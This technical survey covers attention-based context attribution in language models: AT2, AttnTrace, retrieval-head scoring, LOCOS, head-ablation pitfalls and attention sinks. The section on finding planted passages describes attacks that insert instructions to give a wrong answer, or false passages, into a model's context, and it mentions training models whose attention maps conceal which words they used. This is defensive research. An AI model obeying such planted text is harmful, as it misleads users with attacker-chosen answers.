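1. Collect 2,000 examples, each with a prompt and the model's response. For each head $h$ and source $j$, add up the weight on the source's positions and average it over the target's tokens. Call the result $A_{h,j}$.
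2. For each example, make 32 random ablations in which each source has an even chance of being removed. To remove a source, mask its tokens in every head and layer. Record the target's probability each time and convert it to the logit scale, as ContextCite does.
3. Score each source with a weighted sum over the heads,

$$a_j = \sum_h \theta_h A_{h,j}$$

and predict the result of an ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain.

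4. Starting from equal coefficients, adjust $\theta$ until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured results. The correlation is within each example, and the fit averages it over all examples.
5. For a new response, compute $A_{h,j}$ from its attention weights and apply the learned $\theta$.

ContextCite fits a new number for every source in every prompt, whereas AT2 fits one number per attention head (1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B), however long the prompt is. Because AT2's fit maximises a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, only the relative sizes of its scores are meaningful. For example, a score of 2 doesn't predict a fall of 2 in log-probability.

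About half of the coefficients in the trained version of OmniTrace for Qwen2.5-Omni were negative, even though attention weights can't be. This may be because a head that attends to the same kind of text in every prompt can be useful for subtracting weight unrelated to the target.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite needs to run its 32 ablations on each of 2,000 responses. AT2 therefore takes less computation in total once it has been used on more than about 2,000 responses. If the software has saved the attention weights, each new attribution takes almost no extra computation. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't save them, so AT2 has to recompute them, which takes less than half the time of a forward pass. Cohen-Wang's software package, *AT2*, provides trained coefficients for a few popular models, so people using those models can skip the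 training.

### How AT2 compares on three models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured AT2's top-5 drop and LDS on 400 examples from each dataset, treating each sentence of a response as a target. The tests of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini used summarisation and question-answering datasets, with sources taken from the documents in the prompt. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the sources also included that reasoning.

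On both measures, AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient baseline that sums the absolute values of the gradient over each source's tokens. It performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many ablations per response. On Phi-3.5-mini, average attention did very poorly, while AT2 still matched the ablation-based scores. The results appear in charts without printed values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the margins between them.

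Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions did about as well as those trained on the dataset being tested. This suggests that the coefficients mostly describe the model and not the task. AT2 also did well when the sources were sentences, although it was trained on single tokens.

In the football example, the head with the highest coefficient attends to tokens that are clearly relevant to the reply about Rackers' field goals, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attends to unrelated parts of the report. AT2's token scores resemble those from 256 ablations of this prompt. Average attention gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

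The useful heads are in different layers in different models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, so a method that used only the last third of the layers, as OmniTrace does by default, would miss many of them. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, they are spread more evenly across the layers. This is consistent with average attention working better on Llama models than on Phi models, since equal weights are closer to the learned weights when the coefficients are spread out.

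Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to shorten prompts. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, they kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. This improved the answers more than selecting passages with average attention or with 32 ablations per prompt. In this test, the coefficients came from HotpotQA's training questions. The better answers show that the selected passages were useful, but not necessarily that the model had used them the first time.

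### AttnTrace and competing sources

Wang and colleagues weight all heads equally but change how they combine the attention weights within a source. They want to find malicious text after an attacker has planted several passages that each push the model towards the same false answer. They identify two problems with average attention.

Much of the attention weight in a passage falls on a few tokens, often punctuation, and the weights on the rest are noisy. If a 100-token passage has five tokens with a weight of 0.01 and 95 with almost none, its average weight is about 0.0005. AttnTrace averages only the K highest weights in each passage. With K = 5, the score is 0.01, regardless of how many low-weight tokens the passage contains.

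The second problem is that passages with the same effect have to share a head's attention. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the highest weight that any one of $m$ such tokens can receive:

$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\exp\left[-\|q\|\sqrt{2m}\,\sqrt{\lambda/d}\,\right]}$$

In this formula, $q$ is the query, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $\lambda$ measures how much the keys of the $m$ tokens differ. If the keys are identical, $\lambda$ is zero and the limit is $1/m$, so five such tokens can get a weight of at most 0.2 each. But the limit rises quickly as the keys become less alike. If the exponent is $-2\sqrt{m}$, the limit is 0.96 for five tokens and 0.98 for ten, which rules out almost nothing. Wang and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. When they planted more passages while keeping the prompt the same length, the highest weight on any planted token fell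 steadily.

Sharing attention among copies doesn't by itself change the ranking within a head. Under softmax, the ratio between two positions' weights depends only on the difference in their match scores, so for given match scores, extra copies lower the weight of every other position by the same factor. Averaging over heads can change the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head gives 0.90 to a planted passage and another gives 0.30 to an irrelevant one. Averaged over the two heads, the passages score 0.45 and 0.15. With five copies of the planted passage, the first head gives each copy about 0.20, for an average of 0.10. The irrelevant passage stays at about 0.15 and now ranks above every copy.

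AttnTrace deals with this by drawing random subsets of the passages, running the model on each subset with the same response, and averaging the scores. A subset with only one copy would restore the original order. Giving the second head a coefficient near zero would also restore it, so AT2 could avoid the problem if it had learned the right coefficients.

### Finding planted passages

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. For the first three datasets in the table, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in a long document, then cut the document into 100-word passages. For the other three, they added five false passages per question to a database, and a search system retrieved 50 passages from it. Each method selected five passages, and the table gives the share that were malicious. The table also includes TracLLM, which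 combines several removal-based scores in a search over the prompt, and a "keep one" score, which is the target's probability when the prompt contains only the passage being scored.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
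| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Keep one | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

AttnTrace was the most precise method on every dataset except NarrativeQA, where it tied with TracLLM. It took 22 seconds per response on MuSiQue, compared with 404 for TracLLM and 2 for average attention. Subsampling therefore makes it about ten times slower than using the weights from one run. The much simpler "keep one" score took 4 seconds and came within 0.05 of AttnTrace's precision on all three datasets with planted instructions. AttnTrace's advantage was clearer on the false passages, especially in HotpotQA.

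Each prompt in the test contains five copies of the cause, which favours methods that can handle redundancy. Leave-one-out may not do this badly on ordinary prompts.

AT2 beat average attention on all three datasets with planted instructions and lost to it on all three with false passages. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that AT2's coefficients work about equally well whatever the training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads may depend on the task. A head that helps detect instructions may not help detect false facts, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests included neither kind of attack. Passage length may also have contributed. AT2 adds up the weight on a passage, while this version of average attention divides by the number of tokens, and only the datasets with planted instructions had passages of equal length.

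### What AT2 inherits from its ablations

AT2 learns to predict the results of one kind of ablation, which produces unusual prompts. In training, each source is a single token that is removed half of the time, so the model scores its response with about half of the tokens missing. Heads that help predict the results of these ablations get high coefficients. Using those coefficients to estimate the effect of removing one sentence from an intact document assumes that the same heads matter there. AT2's good results with sentences as sources support this assumption for the datasets tested.

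AT2's predictions are also sums, as in ContextCite, so it cannot represent a source that matters only when another is missing. But when facts are duplicated, it can do better than ablating the prompt, because it learns its coefficients from many examples, including ones where a fact appears only once. A head that gets a high coefficient from those examples can raise the score of every copy in a new prompt, even if removing any single copy would have no effect. This may be part of why 87% of the passages that AT2 identified on MuSiQue were malicious, against 17% for leave-one-out. However, the high score would mislead a user who wants to know whether the answer would change without one particular copy.

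Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another limit, which is that a model's attention contributes to its whole prediction, before it picks a word. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text that favours each. When it then writes "cat", some of its attention weight is still on the text that favoured "dog". The ablations measure the probability of the word actually written, so AT2 can learn from them which heads are useful on average, but it can't separate the two kinds of text within one head's weights.

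A related weakness in the evaluation is that the top-k drop and LDS use ablations to test AT2 and the trained version of OmniTrace, which both learn from random ablations. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that these two measures tend to favour methods based on leave-one-out, and that its own measure ranked the methods differently, particularly on two Qwen models. The planted passages are a more independent check for AT2, and its results on them were mixed.

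## Does a head use the source it attends to?

AT2 gives some heads a high coefficient and others a coefficient near zero, because attention weight predicts the effect of removing a source only in some heads. A single head's high weight on a sentence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the head carries information from that sentence to the output. Since 2019, researchers have disputed how strong this evidence is, at first by studying small text classifiers with one or two layers of attention.

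### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with leave-one-out effects using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On two sets of film reviews, τ averaged 0.30 to 0.34, so about two thirds of word pairs came in the same order. In a task that separated posts about baseball from posts about hockey, τ averaged 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. Gradients agreed with leave-one-out effects better than attention weights did, with τ higher by more than 0.2 on average.

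When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, instead of a recurrent one, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher. In a recurrent network, each word's vector also contains information about other words, so a weight on that vector isn't a weight on that word alone.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the word "waste" has a high weight, and the model gives a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive. They found a very different set of weights, which emphasised "was" instead, that gave the same probability. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Such results can occur because a weighted average always lies within the range of the values it averages. If each word's vector alone would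 give a logit between −5 and −4, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.007 and 0.018.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero in topic and review-rating classifiers, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. But in their main models, removing the top item left the decision unchanged for about 86% to 91% of documents, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences in a document may each be enough to classify it, which is another case of the redundancy problem.

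They then removed items one at a time until the decision changed. Removing items in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than removing them in random order. Ordering them by the gradient with respect to each weight often took fewer still. In 10 of 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the documents.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and had searched for new weights for each text separately. A trained model might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to keep the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. The resulting weights were less useful than the original ones when imposed on a simpler network. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based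 Explanations* (2019) also trained whole models, but to keep attention weight off a chosen set of words. People found these models' attention maps more believable as explanations than the maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's training scheme.

Jain and Wallace's alternative weights show that a prediction doesn't determine the weights behind it. This doesn't show that the model ignored "waste", just as a second copy of a fact in a prompt doesn't show that the model ignored the first. Serrano and Smith's result is more relevant to attribution because they removed items the model had attended to and measured the effect. In both papers, the prediction depended on a single weighted average, so its weights were more likely to explain the prediction than the weights of one head among a thousand in a language model. They still explained it poorly, which is a reason for caution about language models, but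 we can't apply the papers' figures to those models.

### Redirecting attention in language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied the question in models that generate text (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two small Llama models). They added a constant to the match scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in every head and layer, before the softmax. With the largest constant, 2.0, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. This is modest, since adding 2.0 to a match score can multiply a weight by up to 7.4. They checked the rise only for tokens five positions back, though they report effects at distances of up to 90.

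Dangal and Shakya found no significant effect on GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. On OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at long ones roughly cancelled out. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, but this result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what the model has computed at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

The experiment supports this less well than it first appears. The effects are percentage-point changes in "degradation", which the paper defines as the fall in average attention weight between a distance of five tokens and a longer distance. If the same definition applies here, the test measured attention again, not the model's predictions. Even a clear null result would apply only to words such as "the" and "of". Extra attention to "21" in the football report could change the answer even if extra attention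 to a preposition does nothing.

A second test did measure behaviour. The models read four facts about invented names, and a trial counted as correct if the model ranked the right name above the other three (25% by chance). With the fact 80 tokens back, GPT-2 was correct in 10% of trials, Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5% and OPT-1.3B in 84%. At the same distance, average attention had fallen by 92%, 90% and 82% respectively. Models whose attention fell more were less accurate, although Dangal and Shakya say that the fall in attention doesn't predict retrieval. The comparison can't show whether it does, because it covers only three models, which also differ in size and training.

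Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested this more directly, one head at a time. The English pronoun "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of a noun that may be in an earlier sentence. A model is scored as correct if it gives the translation with the right pronoun a higher probability than the versions with wrong ones. Maka and colleagues fixed the share of a head's attention that went from one token to another, such as from the German pronoun to the noun it refers to, and spread the rest over the other tokens in the original proportions. Setting the share to 0.01 tests whether the model needs the head to attend there, and setting it to 0.99 tests whether more attention would help.

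Forcing some heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual language model, to attend to a relevant token made the model more accurate. With head 15 in layer 21, accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points from a baseline of 83.1%. Other heads attended strongly to a relevant token, but accuracy barely depended on that attention. Head 9 in layer 14, for example, attends from the ambiguous word in the translation to its English counterpart. Maka and colleagues varied the share of attention on that counterpart from 0.01 to 0.99 and found no statistically significant change in accuracy at any setting. If accuracy had failed to rise only because the head already attended enough, reducing its attention should have lowered accuracy.

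They suggest that other heads attend to the same words and make up for the loss. The result would also make sense if head 9's output had no effect on the choice of pronoun. Telling these explanations apart would require redirecting several such heads together. Either way, someone who saw only head 9's high weight on the English pronoun would have wrongly concluded that the translation depended on it.

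### A high weight can have a small effect

An unresponsive head is less puzzling if we consider what it writes, which for each position is the attention weight multiplied by the vector $W_O v_j$. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argued that looking at the weight alone neglects half of this product. They proposed measuring the length of the whole contribution:

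$$\|\alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j\| = \alpha_{t,j}\, \|W_O v_j\|$$

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.60 to a position whose vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.10 to a position whose vector has length 2. Their contributions have lengths 0.06 and 0.20, so the second position contributes more than three times as much with a sixth of the weight. The difference between weight and contribution matters most for attention sinks, which are positions, often the first token, that receive high weight but contribute little content. In Dangal and Shakya's measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, the average weight on a token 100 positions back was 3.7 times the weight on a token five positions back, because the more distant token in their samples could be the first token of the text.

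A long contribution vector may raise the probability of the answer, lower it, or affect only unrelated words. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki" (the values are illustrative, not measured). The first has an attention weight of 0.30, but its vector is at right angles to the direction that raises the logit of "Yuki", so its direct contribution is about 0. The second has a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. Ranking the heads by attention would put the first one on top, even though only the second directly raises the logit of "Yuki".

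### How researchers first identified retrieval heads

The distinction between reading and writing affects the search for retrieval heads, the heads that carry information from the context into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for them with needle-in-a-haystack prompts, in which a short passage (the needle) sits inside a long irrelevant text and the model has to repeat it. A head counts as copying a token if three things are true at the same step: the head's highest attention weight is on that token, the token is in the needle, and the model generates the same token. In the notation that Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, use, the head's score on one prompt is

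$$\text{retrieval score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $g_h$ is the set of tokens the head copied and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle. A head that copied nine of ten needle tokens would score 0.9. The final score is the average over many prompts.

As a control, Wu and colleagues masked random non-retrieval heads, and the model could still find the needle. So retrieval heads matter for finding the needle, beyond having a striking attention pattern. But the criterion depends only on where a head's attention weight is highest and whether the token there matches the one the model generates. It doesn't include what the head wrote, so a head can count as copying a word that another head may have produced.

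The criterion also misses any head that retrieves without copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a model may paraphrase the context or reason from it, so that the token it attends to differs from the token it writes. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and helps to write "Yuki" would score zero, even if the answer depended heavily on that head. Gema and colleagues measured the effect with NoLiMa, a benchmark of needle prompts in which the model must infer the answer from the needle's meaning, and the answer may share no words with the needle. The highest score of any head fell from 0.97 on ordinary needle prompts to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

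### LOCOS scores what a head writes

Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), the method that Gema and colleagues propose, starts from the direct push, $\phi_{t,j} = u_{y_t}^\top\, \alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j$, that position $j$ gives to the correct answer token $y_t$ through one head. A head could have large values of $\phi$ everywhere because it always favours common words, for example. To correct for this, LOCOS compares the needle with an equally long stretch of the other text. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the head can read $N$ tokens in total, the score at step $t$ is

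$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

and the head's final score is the average over all answer tokens in the prompts that the model answered correctly. In Gema and colleagues' illustrative example, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token prompt contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is about 4.5. This head gets 12 times as much of its push from outside the needle as from inside it. A high LOCOS score therefore means that the push is unusually dense in the needle, not that most of it comes from there.

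To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads and measured ROUGE-L on 800 new NoLiMa prompts. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the correct one. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads disabled. Disabling the 50 heads with the highest LOCOS scores lowered this to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads by token matching lowered it only to 0.292 when the matching used ordinary needle prompts, and to 0.337 when it used NoLiMa itself. Disabling just the top five heads from the NoLiMa matching raised the score to 0.428. Disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358.

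Gema and colleagues disabled each head by replacing its query with a fixed average vector, so its attention no longer depended on what the model was writing. The head still produced an output, roughly an average over the whole prompt. The test therefore shows that the answers depended on where these heads attended. It doesn't separately test what they wrote, which LOCOS uses to rank them.

Gema and colleagues checked whether the result could be circular, since a method that picks heads for making the answer more likely will naturally find heads whose removal makes it less likely. They disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they say also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed close to the baseline. Disabling the top heads left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts nearly intact, so the damage wasn't general.

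The effect was large on other tasks too. Disabling the top 50 heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MuSiQue, where questions require facts from several paragraphs, from 0.55 to 0.08. But in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, disabling heads chosen by token matching reduced MuSiQue accuracy more than disabling LOCOS heads did. Across six models and two benchmarks, disabling LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in six of the 12 combinations.

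### Attention with a better comparison

Unlike token matching, LOCOS uses what the head writes and contrasts the needle with the rest of the prompt. Gema and colleagues separated these two differences with an attention-only version that keeps the contrast but replaces $\phi_{t,j}$ with the attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$. The table gives ROUGE-L after disabling the top heads found by each method. A lower score means the model needed those heads more.

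| Model and number of heads disabled | LOCOS | Attention-only contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 50 heads | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B, 50 heads | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B, 20 heads | 0.369 | 0.118 |

On Qwen3-8B, token matching scored 0.292, the attention-only contrast 0.148 and LOCOS 0.000, where lower is better. So about half of LOCOS's advantage over token matching came from using attention weights better, and the other half from looking at what the heads write. The attention-only contrast and LOCOS did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and the attention-only contrast did much better on Gemma-3-27B.

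LOCOS can fail because it measures only the direct path from a head to the logits, and later layers may amplify, cancel or transform what the head writes. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for this on Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that approximates the effect of the later layers. The corrected version did nearly as well as the attention-only contrast when they disabled many heads, but its top-ranked heads were worse choices. They conclude that on this model, where a head attends is a better guide to its importance than any linear measure they tried of what it writes.

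Activation patching tests each head without assuming a direct path. It runs the model once with the needle and once with the needle removed or scrambled, copies a single head's output from the first run into the second, and measures how far the correct answer recovers. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of LOCOS's top ten on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Two random sets of ten would usually share none, so the methods agree to some extent, but most of their top ten heads differ.

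Neither list is obviously right. Patching one head at a time may miss a head whose effect other heads duplicate, for the same reason that leave-one-out misses duplicated sentences. LOCOS may give a high score to a head whose effect later layers cancel. On Gemma-3-12B, its top ten included several heads from the first layer, and patching's top ten included none of them. A high score for a single head doesn't establish that the model's output depended on it. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the top LOCOS heads as collectively important, which their experiments with 50 heads support.

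### Can we trust head ablation?

All of these comparisons use an intervention on the heads as the standard, so a faulty intervention would make the wrong method look good. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such a fault in existing code. In GPT-2 small, each layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end and multiplies them by one shared output matrix. Removing a head requires setting its section to zero before the multiplication. The code set a section to zero after the multiplication, when every number is already a mixture of all 12 heads, so it deleted a slice of the whole layer's output instead of removing a single head.

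Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The prompt contained four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. One of the versions was wrong, so the disagreement doesn't mean that head ablation gives arbitrary answers. But both versions run without an error and produce a plausible ranking. Huang proposes an automatic test that the intervention changes only the chosen head's section.

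With the correct version, the ranking of all 144 heads was very stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between two halves of the examples. Huang chose the top five heads on one half and tested them on the other. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, or its probability by about a third. The average drop in log-probability was 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers.

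It is less clear whether the five heads were specific to copying. Huang found that removing them hurt copying more than simple addition, but this gap was not significantly larger than with random heads ($p = 0.078$), and the advantage over random heads was weaker in a larger rerun ($p = 0.274$). Some of the five may be heads that GPT-2 needs for almost everything, and four of them are in the first two layers. The heads selected in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, did pass the same test.

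Huang could compare copying with arithmetic only by measuring log-probabilities. If accuracy were the only measure, a head might look irrelevant on either task. GPT-2 small got 0% of the additions right, so its accuracy couldn't fall any further, and it got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so a head could reduce the model's confidence considerably without changing its answer.

Setting a head's output to zero can also cause damage unrelated to the information lost, because later layers never received such an input in training. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a common alternative, mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset. Huang didn't test whether the five heads would also stand out under mean ablation.

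### The choice of random heads

Controls are even more important for vision-language models, which read images and text together. Several recent papers rank these models' heads by how much they attend to the part of the image that a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, varied the details of this ranking on Qwen3-VL-8B and compared the resulting top 100 heads. Two random halves of the same data gave lists with 96 to 99 heads in common. Changing the set of images left a median of 84 in common, changing the type of question left 55, and reading the attention from different tokens, such as the words of the question instead of the last token of the prompt, left only 49. The set of heads identified as attending to the object therefore depends on which token's attention is measured.

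Kadir and Sonntag then tested 12 such lists in two ways. They first masked the image from all the heads on a list and measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, minus the same drop for an unrelated image. The net drop was about 0.12 for the two lists that used requests such as "Find the truck" and read the attention from the words of the request. Sets of random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. None of the lists based on the last token had a larger effect than its random controls, even though every head on them had attended strongly to the right part of the image.

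In the second test, they forced all the image attention of a list's heads onto one of four pictures in a grid. If the heads carry what they attend to into the answer, the correct option should become more likely when they attend to the correct picture than when they attend to a wrong one. It often did, but no list did better than random heads from the same layers. The effect also varied widely among the random sets. Attending to the correct picture rather than a wrong one made the correct answer 0.84 more likely for one set and 0.34 less likely for another.

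Kadir and Sonntag examine two earlier papers, one based on steering and one on masking, that each compared the selected heads with only one random set of heads. Results for random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so the same steering result could look impressive or worthless depending on which set was drawn.

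## Why can the attended position differ from where the information began?

Even when a head passes on what it reads, its highest weight may fall on a comma, a full stop or the first token of the prompt, none of which states the fact in the answer. A head reads the vector at each position rather than the token itself, and after the first few layers that vector can hold information from any earlier position.

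### Information moves before a late head reads it

In the football report, early heads could copy "21" and "25" from a few tokens back to the full stop that ends the sentence about Rackers' kicks. A late head could then get the numbers from the full stop while giving almost no weight to the tokens "21" and "25".

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) shows that information can move between positions as early as layer 1. Its experiments used words that span two tokens and copied the output of one component at a time, at the second token, from one run of the model into another. Patches before layer 1 had no effect, because the second position still held information only about its own token. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, more than patching any other single component. Layer 1 also moved information between positions in ordinary text, but with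 about an eighth of the causal effect.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, traced information over a longer route. In their prompts, one person loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. Each prompt ends with "John feels very", which the model should continue with "excited" or "nervous". In Pythia-2.8b, important heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John's taste in parties. These heads wrote to the repeated "John" and to "feels" near the end of the prompt, where later heads read the result. Someone who looked only at those later heads would see attention on "feels", several steps away from "hates".

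To measure how much information the commas carried, Tigges and colleagues replaced value vectors with ones from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They froze the attention weights so that attention couldn't shift away from the altered positions.

| Vectors replaced | Change in the logit difference between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including the commas | −75% |
| Phrases only, with the original commas | −38% |
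| Commas only | −37% |

The commas carried as much information as the phrases. In a version with full stops, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15. If this trend continues, attention to the original words will be a less reliable guide in longer prompts, where people most need attribution.

These stories follow a template, but the effect also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues identified a direction in the model's vectors that represents sentiment, and chose reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing this direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that drop, lowering accuracy to 82%.

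Other models rely on punctuation less. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on short logic puzzles. They then copied the vector at the first full stop of one puzzle, after "Ben is purple", to the full stop after "Dave is nice" in another. If the model then answers "Is Ben purple?" correctly, the copied vector must have contained the fact. On GPT-2, the swap worked best at layer 4. On a DeepSeek model, the success rate rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. The swap had little effect on a Gemma model at any layer.

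Chauhan and colleagues also report that full stops and question marks are together necessary and sufficient for the answer in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. This is weaker evidence that punctuation stores facts, because the five layers are GPT-2's last five and the question mark comes at the end of the prompt. If the model gives its answer at the last position, the information has to be there by the final layers, whether or not the last token is punctuation.

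### Attention sinks

High weight on the first token usually has a different explanation. A head's weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant, so the weight has to go somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The match score is high despite the short key because the key points in a similar direction to the queries. Because the value vector is short, the position adds very little to the head's output.

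*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out what happens if the value is close to zero. Counting the first token as position 0 and leaving out the output matrix, the head's output is

$$o_t \approx (1 - \alpha_{t,0}) \sum_{j \ge 1} \tilde{\alpha}_{t,j}\, v_j$$

where $\tilde{\alpha}_{t,j}$ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to one. The sink therefore acts as a volume control. With a weight of 0.9 on the first token, the head writes at a tenth of the strength it would have without the sink.

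This explains why removing the first token can harm a model so much. If we mask it, the output of a head that was nearly inactive becomes ten times as strong. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that removing the start-of-text token can badly degrade models that learned to rely on it, even though many of the heads that attend to it may be expendable. The first token can therefore have a large leave-one-out score even though it contributed no content. Sinks also seem to limit how much information mixes between positions. In Gemma 7B, a change to one early token spreads further into other positions when the prompt has no start token.

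In GPT-2, the attention sink depends on a bias in the queries, the way the first MLP layer transforms the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that disrupting any of these weakens, removes or moves the sink. Each of the three is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks, so a remedy designed for one model may not work on another. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried giving the heads a separate, learnable place to put unwanted attention weight. Some heads used it, but others kept attending to the first token.

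Sinks may sometimes hold information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of vision-language models, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds structured, global information that shapes the output. That is plausible for sinks on image patches, which can hold information about the whole scene. But a start token in a left-to-right model can't attend to anything after it, so its vector is the same for every prompt and can't carry information from any particular prompt.

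### A source can change where a head looks

In the example "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", some heads in GPT-2 small attend to "Alice" and copy the name to the output. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped this circuit in 2023, called them Name Movers. As Chen and colleagues describe the circuit, earlier heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice. S-Inhibition heads move this signal from the second "Bob" to the last position, where it changes the Name Movers' queries and so reduces their attention to "Bob". Judged by the Name Movers' attention weights, "Alice" is the source, but these heads attend to it because of the second "Bob". If a third name replaced the second "Bob", the model could not use repetition to favor one of the first two names.

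A source can also act through the keys. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). Heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" partly because other heads have already used information from the first "Aunt" to mark that position as the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed this mark only from the calculation of the match scores, so the heads could still read "Sally" if they attended to it. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

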